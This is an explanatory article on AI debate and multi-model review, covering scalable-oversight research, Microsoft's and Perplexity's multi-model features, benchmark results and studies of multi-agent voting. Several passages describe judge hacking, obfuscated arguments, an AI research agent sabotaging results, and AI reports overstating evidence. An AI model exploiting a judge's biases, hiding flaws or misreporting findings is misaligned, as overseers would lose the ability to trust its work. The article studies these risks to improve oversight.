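# Using AI debate to check analytical findings, and its relation to debate as a method of scalable oversight

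## What it means for AI systems to debate a finding

AI debate is a family of procedures in which two or more AI models, usually large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, criticise, argue over or vote on an answer before anyone relies on it. Companies and analysts use these procedures to catch mistakes in reports. AI safety researchers study them as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work those people cannot check themselves. The two groups often mean different things by "debate".

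### What an analytical conclusion is

The finding under debate is usually an analytical conclusion, a claim that somebody inferred from data and sources. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for intelligence analysts, defines judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". It requires analysts to show which of their statements are information and which are assumptions or judgments. Without the word "intelligence", the definition applies equally well to market forecasts and policy reports.

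The claim that data centres will use twice as much electricity in 2030 as they do today is a forecast that can't be measured directly. An analyst might multiply the number of servers sold by the power each one draws, then adjust for assumptions about how busy the servers will be and how fast chips will become more efficient. Small differences in these assumptions compound when multiplied. *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review from IEA 4E, an international research programme on energy-efficient equipment, gives projections for 2030 that range from just over 200 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) to nearly 8,000. Even the figures for 2020 range from under 200 to 1,200.

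### Why it is harder to check than a sum

Anyone can check a sum by redoing it, and a programmer can check a program by running it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and grid puzzles for its debate experiments because a computer can check each answer against test cases or a hidden solution.

Even a long piece of work can be easy to check if it breaks into separate facts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that an AI system declares free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the system argues, and more checks raise the probability.

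The electricity forecast does not break up like this. Every figure in it can match its source and the forecast can still be wrong, because the analyst overlooked a study or treated one boom year as a trend. So checking citations, a common automatic test, misses a good deal. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call the typical fault "smoothing". A smoothed claim draws on several sources, and some of them support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. They scored claims in AI-written research reports from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and treated 3 or more as materially misleading. Roughly a quarter of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, as did 85% to 93% of those by Google's Gemini Deep Research. An AI judge assigned these scores, so they have some of the uncertainty of any AI check.

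A checker who redoes an analysis and gets a different number has not shown that the original analyst was wrong. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI analysts, in nearly 5,000 runs across three datasets, and had another model discard the runs with invalid methods. On a dataset about television news and political views, the remaining runs still disagreed about the direction of the effect. They disagreed because the analysts made different but defensible choices, such as how many control variables to include and whether to pool data from different years.

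Having an expert read the report doesn't solve the problem either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that one claim can take hours to verify, and one AI-written report may contain hundreds of claims. They asked PhD-level specialists to label claims from AI reports in the specialists' own fields, and hid among them some test claims whose correct labels were already known. Most of the test claims were sentences with a deliberately introduced error. Working without assistance, the specialists labeled 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

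### Three arrangements that share one name

These procedures have three standard roles. The proposer is the model that produces and defends an answer or report, and the critic is the model that looks for faults in it. The judge, a person or a model, decides whether the answer or report is right. Some arrangements leave a role empty, and the electricity claim illustrates the effect.

In *draft and review*, one model writes a report and a second criticises or rewrites it before a person sees it. For example, the drafting model might write that data centre electricity use will double by 2030. The reviewing model objects that this claim rests on a single vendor's sales forecast, and "will double" becomes "could double" in the finished report. No one judges whether the objection was sound unless the analyst who receives the report does.

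In *multi-agent discussion*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the result is whatever they agree on or vote for. For example, three models might separately estimate the growth at 50%, 100% and 110%, then all settle on "about double" after a couple of rounds. Because agreement takes the place of a judge, this method is vulnerable to *shared error*, in which several models make the same mistake. If all three models learned from the same enthusiastic press coverage, their agreement is weak evidence.

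In *judged debate*, models argue over an answer in front of a separate judge, who gives the verdict. For example, one model might argue that electricity use will double and another that it will not, each quoting figures and attacking the other's. The judge, who has not read all the sources, decides which model to believe. The judge can be a person or a language model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a weaker language model reads the exchange and answers the question. Some debates don't fix the sides in advance. Elasky and colleagues, for example, let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds nothing wrong.

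Judged debate has its own ways of failing. *Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worry in particular about people's prior beliefs and biases, which a capable model could learn to exploit. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. A forecast built from four hundred plausible inputs, a few of them wrong, could be an obfuscated argument if the opponent suspects the total but can't tell which inputs are wrong.

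The literature uses "debate" for two different methods. Many papers call discussion among several agents "multi-agent debate", which Elasky and colleagues carefully distinguish from debate before a judge. When a paper reports that debate improves accuracy, it helps to know whether the agents or a judge decided the answer.

To learn whether an opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare judged debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant answers the judge's questions and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that this rule probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues prefer *open consultancy*, where the model defends the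 answer it reached itself. Some form of consultancy is normal outside the laboratory, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in it.

### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the original model to earn high predicted ratings. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the rewards come from an AI judge instead.

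Both methods depend on a judge who can tell good work from bad. Michael and colleagues argue that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. They designed consultancy as a worst case of that situation, in which a non-expert talks alone with an expert who may be arguing for a falsehood. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asks, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

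Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. The term's focus has shifted somewhat from limited human time to limited human ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. People don't have time to evaluate in detail everything it does, so it has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt or somebody's answer when asked whether the room is clean. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for.

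Their example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get only the sound advice out of it without consulting a clinician or a textbook. More time would not be enough, because the group lacks the knowledge to recognise a bad answer.

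An analyst who reviews an AI-written market report could often check its electricity forecast properly in a week, but does not have a week. Safety researchers worry more about findings that a reviewer could not check properly with any amount of time. So far they have mostly studied this problem in experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

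### Where the two lines of work began

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through judged debate. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

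"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a person can settle, without surveying every destination or consideration.

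The scheme depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, though they also give a formal argument about what an idealised debate could achieve. They also foresaw a difficulty with analytical conclusions that combine several pieces of weak evidence, as many forecasts do. A debater can win by exposing one bad step if the whole argument depends on it, but refuting one piece of weak evidence may barely change the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They admit that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

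The 2018 proposal presents debate as a training method. Once the agents have learned to play well, a user can take the opening answer and skip the argument. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting a model to argue both sides only approximates the method, because the full version needs training that sets the two sides against each other. In 2018 language models were too weak to debate this way, and the proposal included thought experiments and a toy game about images.

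Later work brought the idea closer to checking findings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The sketch sets out what would have to be true for debate training to keep such an agent honest.

Multi-agent discussion began with a different aim. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to get better answers from language models by putting the same question to several copies of a model, usually three. Each copy first answered alone. The researchers then added the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt, asked for an updated response, and repeated the step. In one example, the copies must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer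 rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answers 225 and another 595. After reading each other's working, both give the correct answer, 595.

The procedure involves no training, and no copy is rewarded for winning. Du and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal as similar to their own but note that humans assess the debate in the earlier design. Draft and review draws more on ordinary editing than on either paper, with a model as the editor, and some commercial research tools now include it.

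Users of these procedures need to know whether they find errors. A tester can measure this by planting mistakes in a report, then counting how many the critic catches and how many sound passages it attacks. Scalable oversight raises the harder question of whether the procedure helps a judge who could not have found the errors alone. To answer that, the tester has to compare the judge's verdicts with and without the debate, on questions whose answers someone else knows. A procedure can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a critic that lists one real flaw in the electricity forecast among thirty invented ones has found the error, but it has not helped a judge who cannot tell which flaw is real.

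## How commercial tools use several models to check a report

Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity both sell *deep research* tools, which split a user's question into parts, search for sources over several rounds and write a report with citations. In early 2026 both companies began using more than one model on the same question. In Microsoft's Critique, one model drafts the report and another reviews it. Microsoft's Council and Perplexity's Model Council collect separate answers from several models and have another model compare them. None of these features is a judged debate, because no model argues for a position against an opponent.

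### A second model rewrites the draft

Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches a user's work content and the web. Microsoft announced Critique on its Copilot blog on 30 March 2026, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model plans the research, finds sources and writes a draft. A second model reviews the draft and produces an improved report, which goes to the user. According to Microsoft's help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it.

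Claude checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report answers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. If GPT's draft supports a forecast of data centres' electricity use with a press release from a company that sells cooling equipment, Claude could cite a better source that GPT had already found. Claude probably wouldn't add much new evidence, since gauravanand attributes the improvement in citations mainly to better use of existing sources.

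Neither model argues an assigned side. The reviewer is supposed to work "without turning the reviewer into a second author", as gauravanand puts it, but Claude both finds the faults and rewrites the text, so it acts as both critic and judge. In the process Microsoft describes, GPT cannot reply, and the user receives a finished report with no list of objections. If Claude removes a correct claim because it looks weak, the user is unlikely to notice. The user can still reject the report, but has to decide without knowing what the models disagreed about.

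Microsoft has changed how users turn Critique on, though Critique's steps appear unchanged since launch. *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), Microsoft's notice to administrators, originally said that Critique would run whenever a user left the model menu on "Auto". In April Microsoft revised the notice to say that users had to select Critique by name. By August Microsoft's help page described Critique as the default wherever an organisation had enabled Anthropic's models.

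Critique and Council are still previews, open only to organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Microsoft's product roadmap first listed Critique's general release for July 2026, then for December. In late November it still listed the feature as in development. Microsoft postponed Council by the same five months.

In a smaller example, the second model has a more limited job. In *The Monday Morning Agent*, a series from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Ismay and Smith (2026) test a common claim about football. One agent does the analysis and another checks its evidence, numbers, wording and scope. They report that the checker finds mistakes that distort what a result means, including some where every number is right. For example, an analyst agent might correctly count that teams scoring first won 70% of their matches last season, then write that scoring first causes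 teams to win. A check of the wording should catch the causal claim, even though the number matches the data.

Neither of the O'Reilly agents has a side to defend. Ismay and Smith set clear rules for revisions to keep the review accountable, and the checker works from evidence that a person can also inspect. Their episode of 30 November 2026 demonstrates the method on one claim, so it can't show how often such a checker would miss an error or object to a sound sentence.

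### Separate answers, compared by another model

Council, which Microsoft announced together with Critique, shows disagreements to the user. A GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same question at the same time, and each writes a complete report. A third model reads both reports and writes a summary, which Microsoft calls a "cover letter". The user receives the cover letter and both reports.

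The cover letter describes where the two reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. On the electricity question, it might show that one report forecasts a doubling of consumption, while the other forecasts 60% growth on the assumption that chips will become efficient faster. The user then chooses a report or combines the two. Microsoft calls the third model a judge, but the model gives no verdict on which report is right. The two research agents can't answer each other's points because they write their reports separately.

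This arrangement suits an analyst who has time to follow up on the differences between the reports. A user who reads only the cover letter depends on the third model to identify the important differences among what can be hundreds of small ones. The post by gauravanand reports test results for Critique but none for Council, so Microsoft's statements about Council's benefits are only a vendor's claims.

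Perplexity launched Model Council on 5 February 2026, nearly two months earlier. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* reported that only Max subscribers could use it, and only on the web. Model Council sends the question to three models at once. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as an example. A fourth model reads the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes a single answer that notes where the models agreed and where they still differ. Users can also open each model's full response.

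Perplexity's Model Council also doesn't assign models sides to argue, but unlike in Microsoft's Council, a fourth model tries to settle disagreements among the other three. If two models predict that electricity use will double and the third predicts that it will grow by half, the fourth may treat the third's figure as based on old data and leave it out of the main answer. The user gets to decide only the disagreements that the fourth model can't resolve, unless they open the separate responses and compare them.

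Perplexity's published case for the feature is thin. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) summarises it as internal data showing that models' performance varies considerably between tasks such as coding, research and creative work, plus an argument that every model has blind spots. The data are a good reason to pick the right model for each task, but they don't show that combining three models' answers gives a better answer than the best of the three alone.

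Perplexity also treats agreement between models as a reason for confidence, but agreement is weaker evidence when models share errors. *Why consensus is not verification* (Engelland, 2026), a Thomson Reuters Institute article, cites research that found AI errors were highly correlated, even between models from different families.

Engelland also describes a system inside Thomson Reuters, where enterprise architect Zafar Khan built two AI advisors, Adrian and Elara, on the same model and gave each a different analytical framework. Khan's instructions set each advisor's priorities but not its conclusions. The advisors reached different conclusions about a deal by the manufacturer Eaton because their priorities differed. The executive sees where the advisors differ and makes the decision.

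Khan told Engelland that the system is at a "very early" stage, and Engelland gives no measure of whether it improved any decision. The article's ending also contradicts its title. Engelland warns that agreement may only reveal shared blind spots, but then writes that when the advisors agree, "that's your green light". Agreement between two advisors that run on one model should reassure an executive less than agreement between two different models.

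Customer testimonials can mislead readers about how much companies use these features. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Copilot Cowork*, quotes an executive at the investment company Capital Group, but he praises Copilot Cowork, a separate feature that carries out multi-step office tasks. He doesn't mention Critique or Council.

### An agent assigned to attack each investment

Bracket22, a trading firm with one human member, comes closer to a debate. Its founder, Brian Kelly, closed a cryptocurrency hedge fund in early 2025 and later built Bracket22 from AI agents instead of rehiring his staff. It trades cryptocurrencies, shares and commodities with Kelly's own money. *Bracket22's AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs*, in the trade publication Hedgeweek, and *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, both drew on CNBC's reporting.

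An agent named Desmond tests quantitative strategies, and another, Steffi, does technical analysis, looking for signals in market data such as past prices. When they finish their research, a third agent, Doocy, looks for holes in it and tries to overturn the whole investment thesis. Houston, the coordinating agent, collects the results and passes the differing opinions to Kelly, who makes the decision. Kelly keeps the specialist agents apart so that they form their views separately. The details about Doocy come from Wallstreetcn, because Hedgeweek describes only the other three agents.

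Doocy argues an assigned side, the user sees the disagreement, and a human decides. If the thesis is to buy shares in a power company because data centres will need twice as much electricity, Doocy might reply that the share price already reflects that forecast. A judged debate would also give the other agents a turn to defend the thesis, but the tool's description doesn't include one.

An agent that must attack every thesis will attack the good ones too, so Kelly can't infer anything from the fact that Doocy objected and has to judge how strong the objection is. A critic that may agree with the proposer, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, gives the judge a little more information, because its agreement can count in the proposal's favour. But such a critic may agree too easily. Assigning the attack at least guarantees that Kelly gets a case against each trade.

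The evidence that this works is Kelly's own account. He says that his agents and computing cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million a year for staff and related costs at his old fund, and that he is at least ten times more productive. Wallstreetcn points out that he has not disclosed his returns, his largest losses or how he compares with a market benchmark. Good returns alone would not show that Doocy helps. To show that, Kelly would need to record which trades he dropped because of Doocy's objections, then check how those trades would have turned out.

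Wallstreetcn also notes that agents kept apart can still share a blind spot if they use similar models and data.

### Microsoft's test of Critique

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research tools that researchers from Perplexity and several academics published in February 2026. It contains 100 tasks from ten fields, including finance, law and medicine, all based on real requests to Perplexity's research tool. Zhong and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests where users had seemed unhappy with an answer, then used a language model to remove personal details and make the requests more specific, and kept 100. One task, on factory automation in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, requires the market's size, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, named contracts won by Siemens and ABB, and advice for a sales representative.

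Twenty-six experts, among them doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write a scoring sheet, or rubric, for each task. A rubric has about 39 criteria on average. Roughly half concern facts that the report should state correctly, and the rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight. Some weights are negative, for faults such as unsupported claims, and dangerous medical advice can cost up to 500 points. A language model reads the report and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is then

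$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}} \times 100,$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Take a short rubric for the electricity report with positive criteria worth 10, 10 and 5, and a penalty of 10 for unsupported claims. A report that satisfies the first two criteria but also makes unsupported claims earns 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 out of a possible 25, or 40%.

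Microsoft ran Researcher with Critique on all 100 tasks, evaluated each question across five runs, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. Critique scored 57.4. The best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 50.4 with the same grader. gauravanand reports the difference as 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.90, or a relative improvement of 13.88%. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Microsoft took all its rivals' scores from the paper rather than rerunning their systems.

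That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a reviewer, because the two companies' products also differ in their search tools, instructions and underlying models. Microsoft's second comparison, between Researcher with Critique and its own single-model version, comes closer to isolating that effect. Scores with the reviewer were 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. Microsoft also reports a statistically significant improvement in citations, but the text of its post gives no figure.

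If those gains are on the same 100-point scale, the review step raised the overall score by roughly three points. Microsoft's single-model version would then have led Perplexity's system by about four points, so more than half of the advertised seven-point lead would not come from one model checking another.

News coverage confused the two comparisons, and Microsoft's wording probably contributed. Its launch announcement stated that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" on DRACO but did not specify the baseline. Readers would likely assume this meant higher than Researcher's previous score. Technology Record's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork is now available in Frontier* credited the increase to Critique and Council together, though Microsoft published no score for Council. Windows Report's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to Frontier With Multi-Agent AI Workflows* attributed it to Copilot Cowork,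 a different product.

Other articles described the result correctly. Microsoft's newsroom post *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* gives the 13.88% as a lead over Perplexity. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* reports a seven-point lead and adds that Microsoft did not compare Critique with OpenAI's newer, GPT-5-based research tool. The OpenAI systems in the comparison ran on the older o3 and o4-mini models.

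Even the comparison with single-model Researcher doesn't show why the reviewer helped. Claude may catch mistakes that GPT misses in its own work, which is the reason for using two companies' models. But GPT might have produced some or all of the same gain by reviewing its own draft, because more computing would have gone into the report. gauravanand's post reports no test of this and no figures for how much extra computing Critique uses, both of which a customer would want to know before deciding whether to pay for two models.

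The gains also varied by subject, and were statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which involve hard-to-find information. The 100 tasks average only ten per field, and Microsoft reports that scores in these two fields varied widely, so the test may have been too small to detect an improvement from the reviewer there.

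### What a model-graded rubric can measure

A rubric like DRACO's applies the same criteria to every system, and experts chose those criteria, so a higher score usually means that a report contains more of what an expert would expect to find. Microsoft's second comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that Critique's reports are fuller and better presented than GPT's drafts.

The DRACO result is weaker evidence that the reports contain fewer mistakes. On average, 20.1 of DRACO's factual criteria per task reward a correct statement and only 0.4 penalise a wrong one. Negative criteria in the other categories catch some further faults, but a report loses no points for a false statement that the experts' criteria don't mention. Smoothing, the fault that Singha Roy and colleagues found so often in AI-written reports, would often go unpenalised for the same reason. The 2.58-point gain in factual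 accuracy may mean that Claude corrected GPT's errors, that it added facts GPT had left out, or both. The gain alone can't prove that Critique challenges weak claims, although gauravanand reads it that way.

The grader is also a language model, and the scores depend heavily on which model is used. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same systems. The table shows the scores each grader gave, with Microsoft's result for Critique added at the top.

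| System | Graded by Gemini-3-Pro | Graded by GPT-5.2 | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | not reported | 57.4 | not reported |
| Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
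| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

Perplexity's best system scores from 50.4 to 75.5 depending on the grader. So Critique's 57.4 doesn't mean that its reports are 57% correct, and it can't fairly be compared with the 70.5 that Perplexity's system got from a more generous grader. All three graders put the top four systems in the same order but not the rest, although Zhong and colleagues emphasise that the ranking is stable. Gemini-3-Pro scores OpenAI's o3 system about five points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores it about nine points below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be favouring another Claude model's work, but the scores alone can't show that.

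Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 because it was the strictest of the three graders, though a strict grader isn't necessarily accurate. Zhong and colleagues had chosen Gemini-3-Pro as their main grader based on an internal study comparing model grades with human ones, and they ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. Microsoft used the same settings, so its comparison with Perplexity is consistent, but it would be more convincing with results from all three graders.

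The way Zhong and colleagues built the rubrics may also have lowered Perplexity's score. Whenever Perplexity's system scored above 90% on a task, they sent the task back to its expert for revision, which happened to about 45% of tasks. The revisions made the benchmark harder for every system, but they targeted Perplexity's strengths, and no similar step targeted Microsoft's. Some of Microsoft's seven-point lead could come from this, though nobody has measured how much.

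The lead is also small compared with the effect of a model upgrade. With GPT-5.2 as grader, Perplexity's score rose by 7.1 points when it moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A ranking from March 2026 is therefore weak evidence of which company's tool is better at the end of the year. The comparison between Researcher with and without a reviewer should stay valid for longer, though a better drafting model might leave the reviewer less to fix.

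A company that wants fewer mistakes in its reports needs to know how many false claims Claude removes from GPT's drafts and how many true ones it wrongly changes. Those numbers are missing, but tests of AI reviewers on academic papers with known errors come closer to providing them.

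## What happens when models discuss until they agree

In Microsoft's and Perplexity's council features, each model finishes its answer before seeing the others'. In multi-agent discussion, models can influence one another's answers, so if several agree on a figure for electricity use, their agreement may be weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

### From separate answers to a shared one

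*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises the usual procedure. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, the agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own in rounds. After a set number of rounds, or once the agents agree, a vote picks the most common answer or a model writes a synthesis. A vote taken before any discussion is ordinary majority voting, so a researcher can find out what discussion adds by comparing that vote with the final one.

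The details vary by system. Each agent may read all the others' answers or only a few, or a central agent may collect the answers and write the update. In *Medea*, an AI agent for therapeutic discovery, three different language models assess competing arguments, vote with weights based on their confidence, discuss until they agree, and summarise the decision. *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, starts a discussion only if agreement among the first answers is below a set threshold, such as 80%. This saves computing, but no discussion takes place if every agent makes the same mistake at the start.

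### How much of the gain comes from voting

Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a forecast is sound, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three models are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, without any model reading another's answer. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one model. If they give one shared answer on half the questions and independent answers on the rest, the vote is right 74.2% of the time.

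Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent models are each right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With more than two options, each model need only be more likely to give the correct answer than any other. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote then becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent voters grows. By the same reasoning, if each model's most likely answer is the same wrong one, adding voters makes that result more certain.

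Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. For both models, the early vote scored higher on average than discussion. Qwen's difference comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same. Llama's difference is more general, with the vote ahead on five of the seven benchmarks.

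Discussion also produces more text than a single round of answers, so a fair test gives the vote the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares three agents answering over three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers, using 23 open models. Discussion beat a single model but tied with or lost to the vote, while processing 3.4 times as much text. Some discussion transcripts were too long for a model to take in fully. Correcting this moved discussion from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it, so earlier studies with the same fault may have underrated discussion.

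Models also change their answers when they are simply asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. Even with no information about the others, 37% of the answers changed.

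A vote on the first answers raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.2%. Accuracy rose to 77.4% when each copy of the model reconsidered alone before the vote, and it was the same when the copies read one another's reasoning instead. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading one another's reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

The table puts these results side by side. The vote in the last row is the nine-answer one.

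| Models and test | One model | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Five copies of Llama3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Five copies of GPT-4o, exam questions | 75.1% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Average of 23 open models, four benchmarks | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

A developer who compares only the first and last columns would conclude that discussion works in all four cases.

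### Why talking can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a *martingale*, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer (the probability that it will give that answer) is a martingale during a discussion.

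The proof models an agent's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent chooses its answer by drawing a ball at random. For every answer it then reads, including its own, it adds one ball of that answer's colour.

Suppose three agents each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. On average, 2.1 of their three answers will be right, so the expected share of right-answer balls after one round is

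$$\frac{7 + 2.1}{10 + 3} = 0.7$$

If all three answers in a round are right, the share rises to 77%, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 54%. The average stays at 70% however many rounds follow.

The theorem requires that each agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy did stay nearly constant from round to round.

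The important assumption is that an agent adds the same ball whether the argument behind an answer is excellent or nonsense. *When Debate Helps* (2026) calls this kind of interaction "truth-agnostic". So the theorem shows that repeatedly counting how many agents give each answer doesn't help, but leaves open whether a good argument would. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues, who model the agents differently and find conditions under which discussion beats the vote.

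Discussion can also make the group less accurate even when the models' average accuracy doesn't change. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote before any discussion would be right 78.4% of the time. If the models instead talk until they always agree, and their average accuracy stays at 70%, the group is right only 70% of the time.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the theorem by adding *private critique*, which is an agent's own assessment of the arguments it has read. In the urn, critique adds extra balls. If it adds them in the same proportions as the agent's current beliefs, the average still doesn't move. If it gives the right answer more than that, the expected belief in the right answer rises by

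$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

where δ is the expected number of right-answer balls beyond the proportional share, S is the number of balls already in the urn and C is the number added that round.

Suppose critique adds two balls to the urn from the earlier example. With the agent's belief in the right answer at 70%, that answer's proportional share is 1.4 balls. If critique gives it 1.8 on average, δ is 0.4 and belief rises by 0.4/15, from 70% to 72.7%. The next round starts with 15 balls in the urn, so equally good critique adds 0.4/20, or two percentage points. The gains keep shrinking as the urn fills. If critique favours wrong answers, δ is negative and discussion moves the agent away from the right answer.

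Meanwhile the agents read more and more of the same text, and their answers grow more alike. With N agents and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the vote is worth only about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. This would explain why accuracy often rises in the first round or two and then falls: the benefit of critique shrinks while the benefit of voting wears away.

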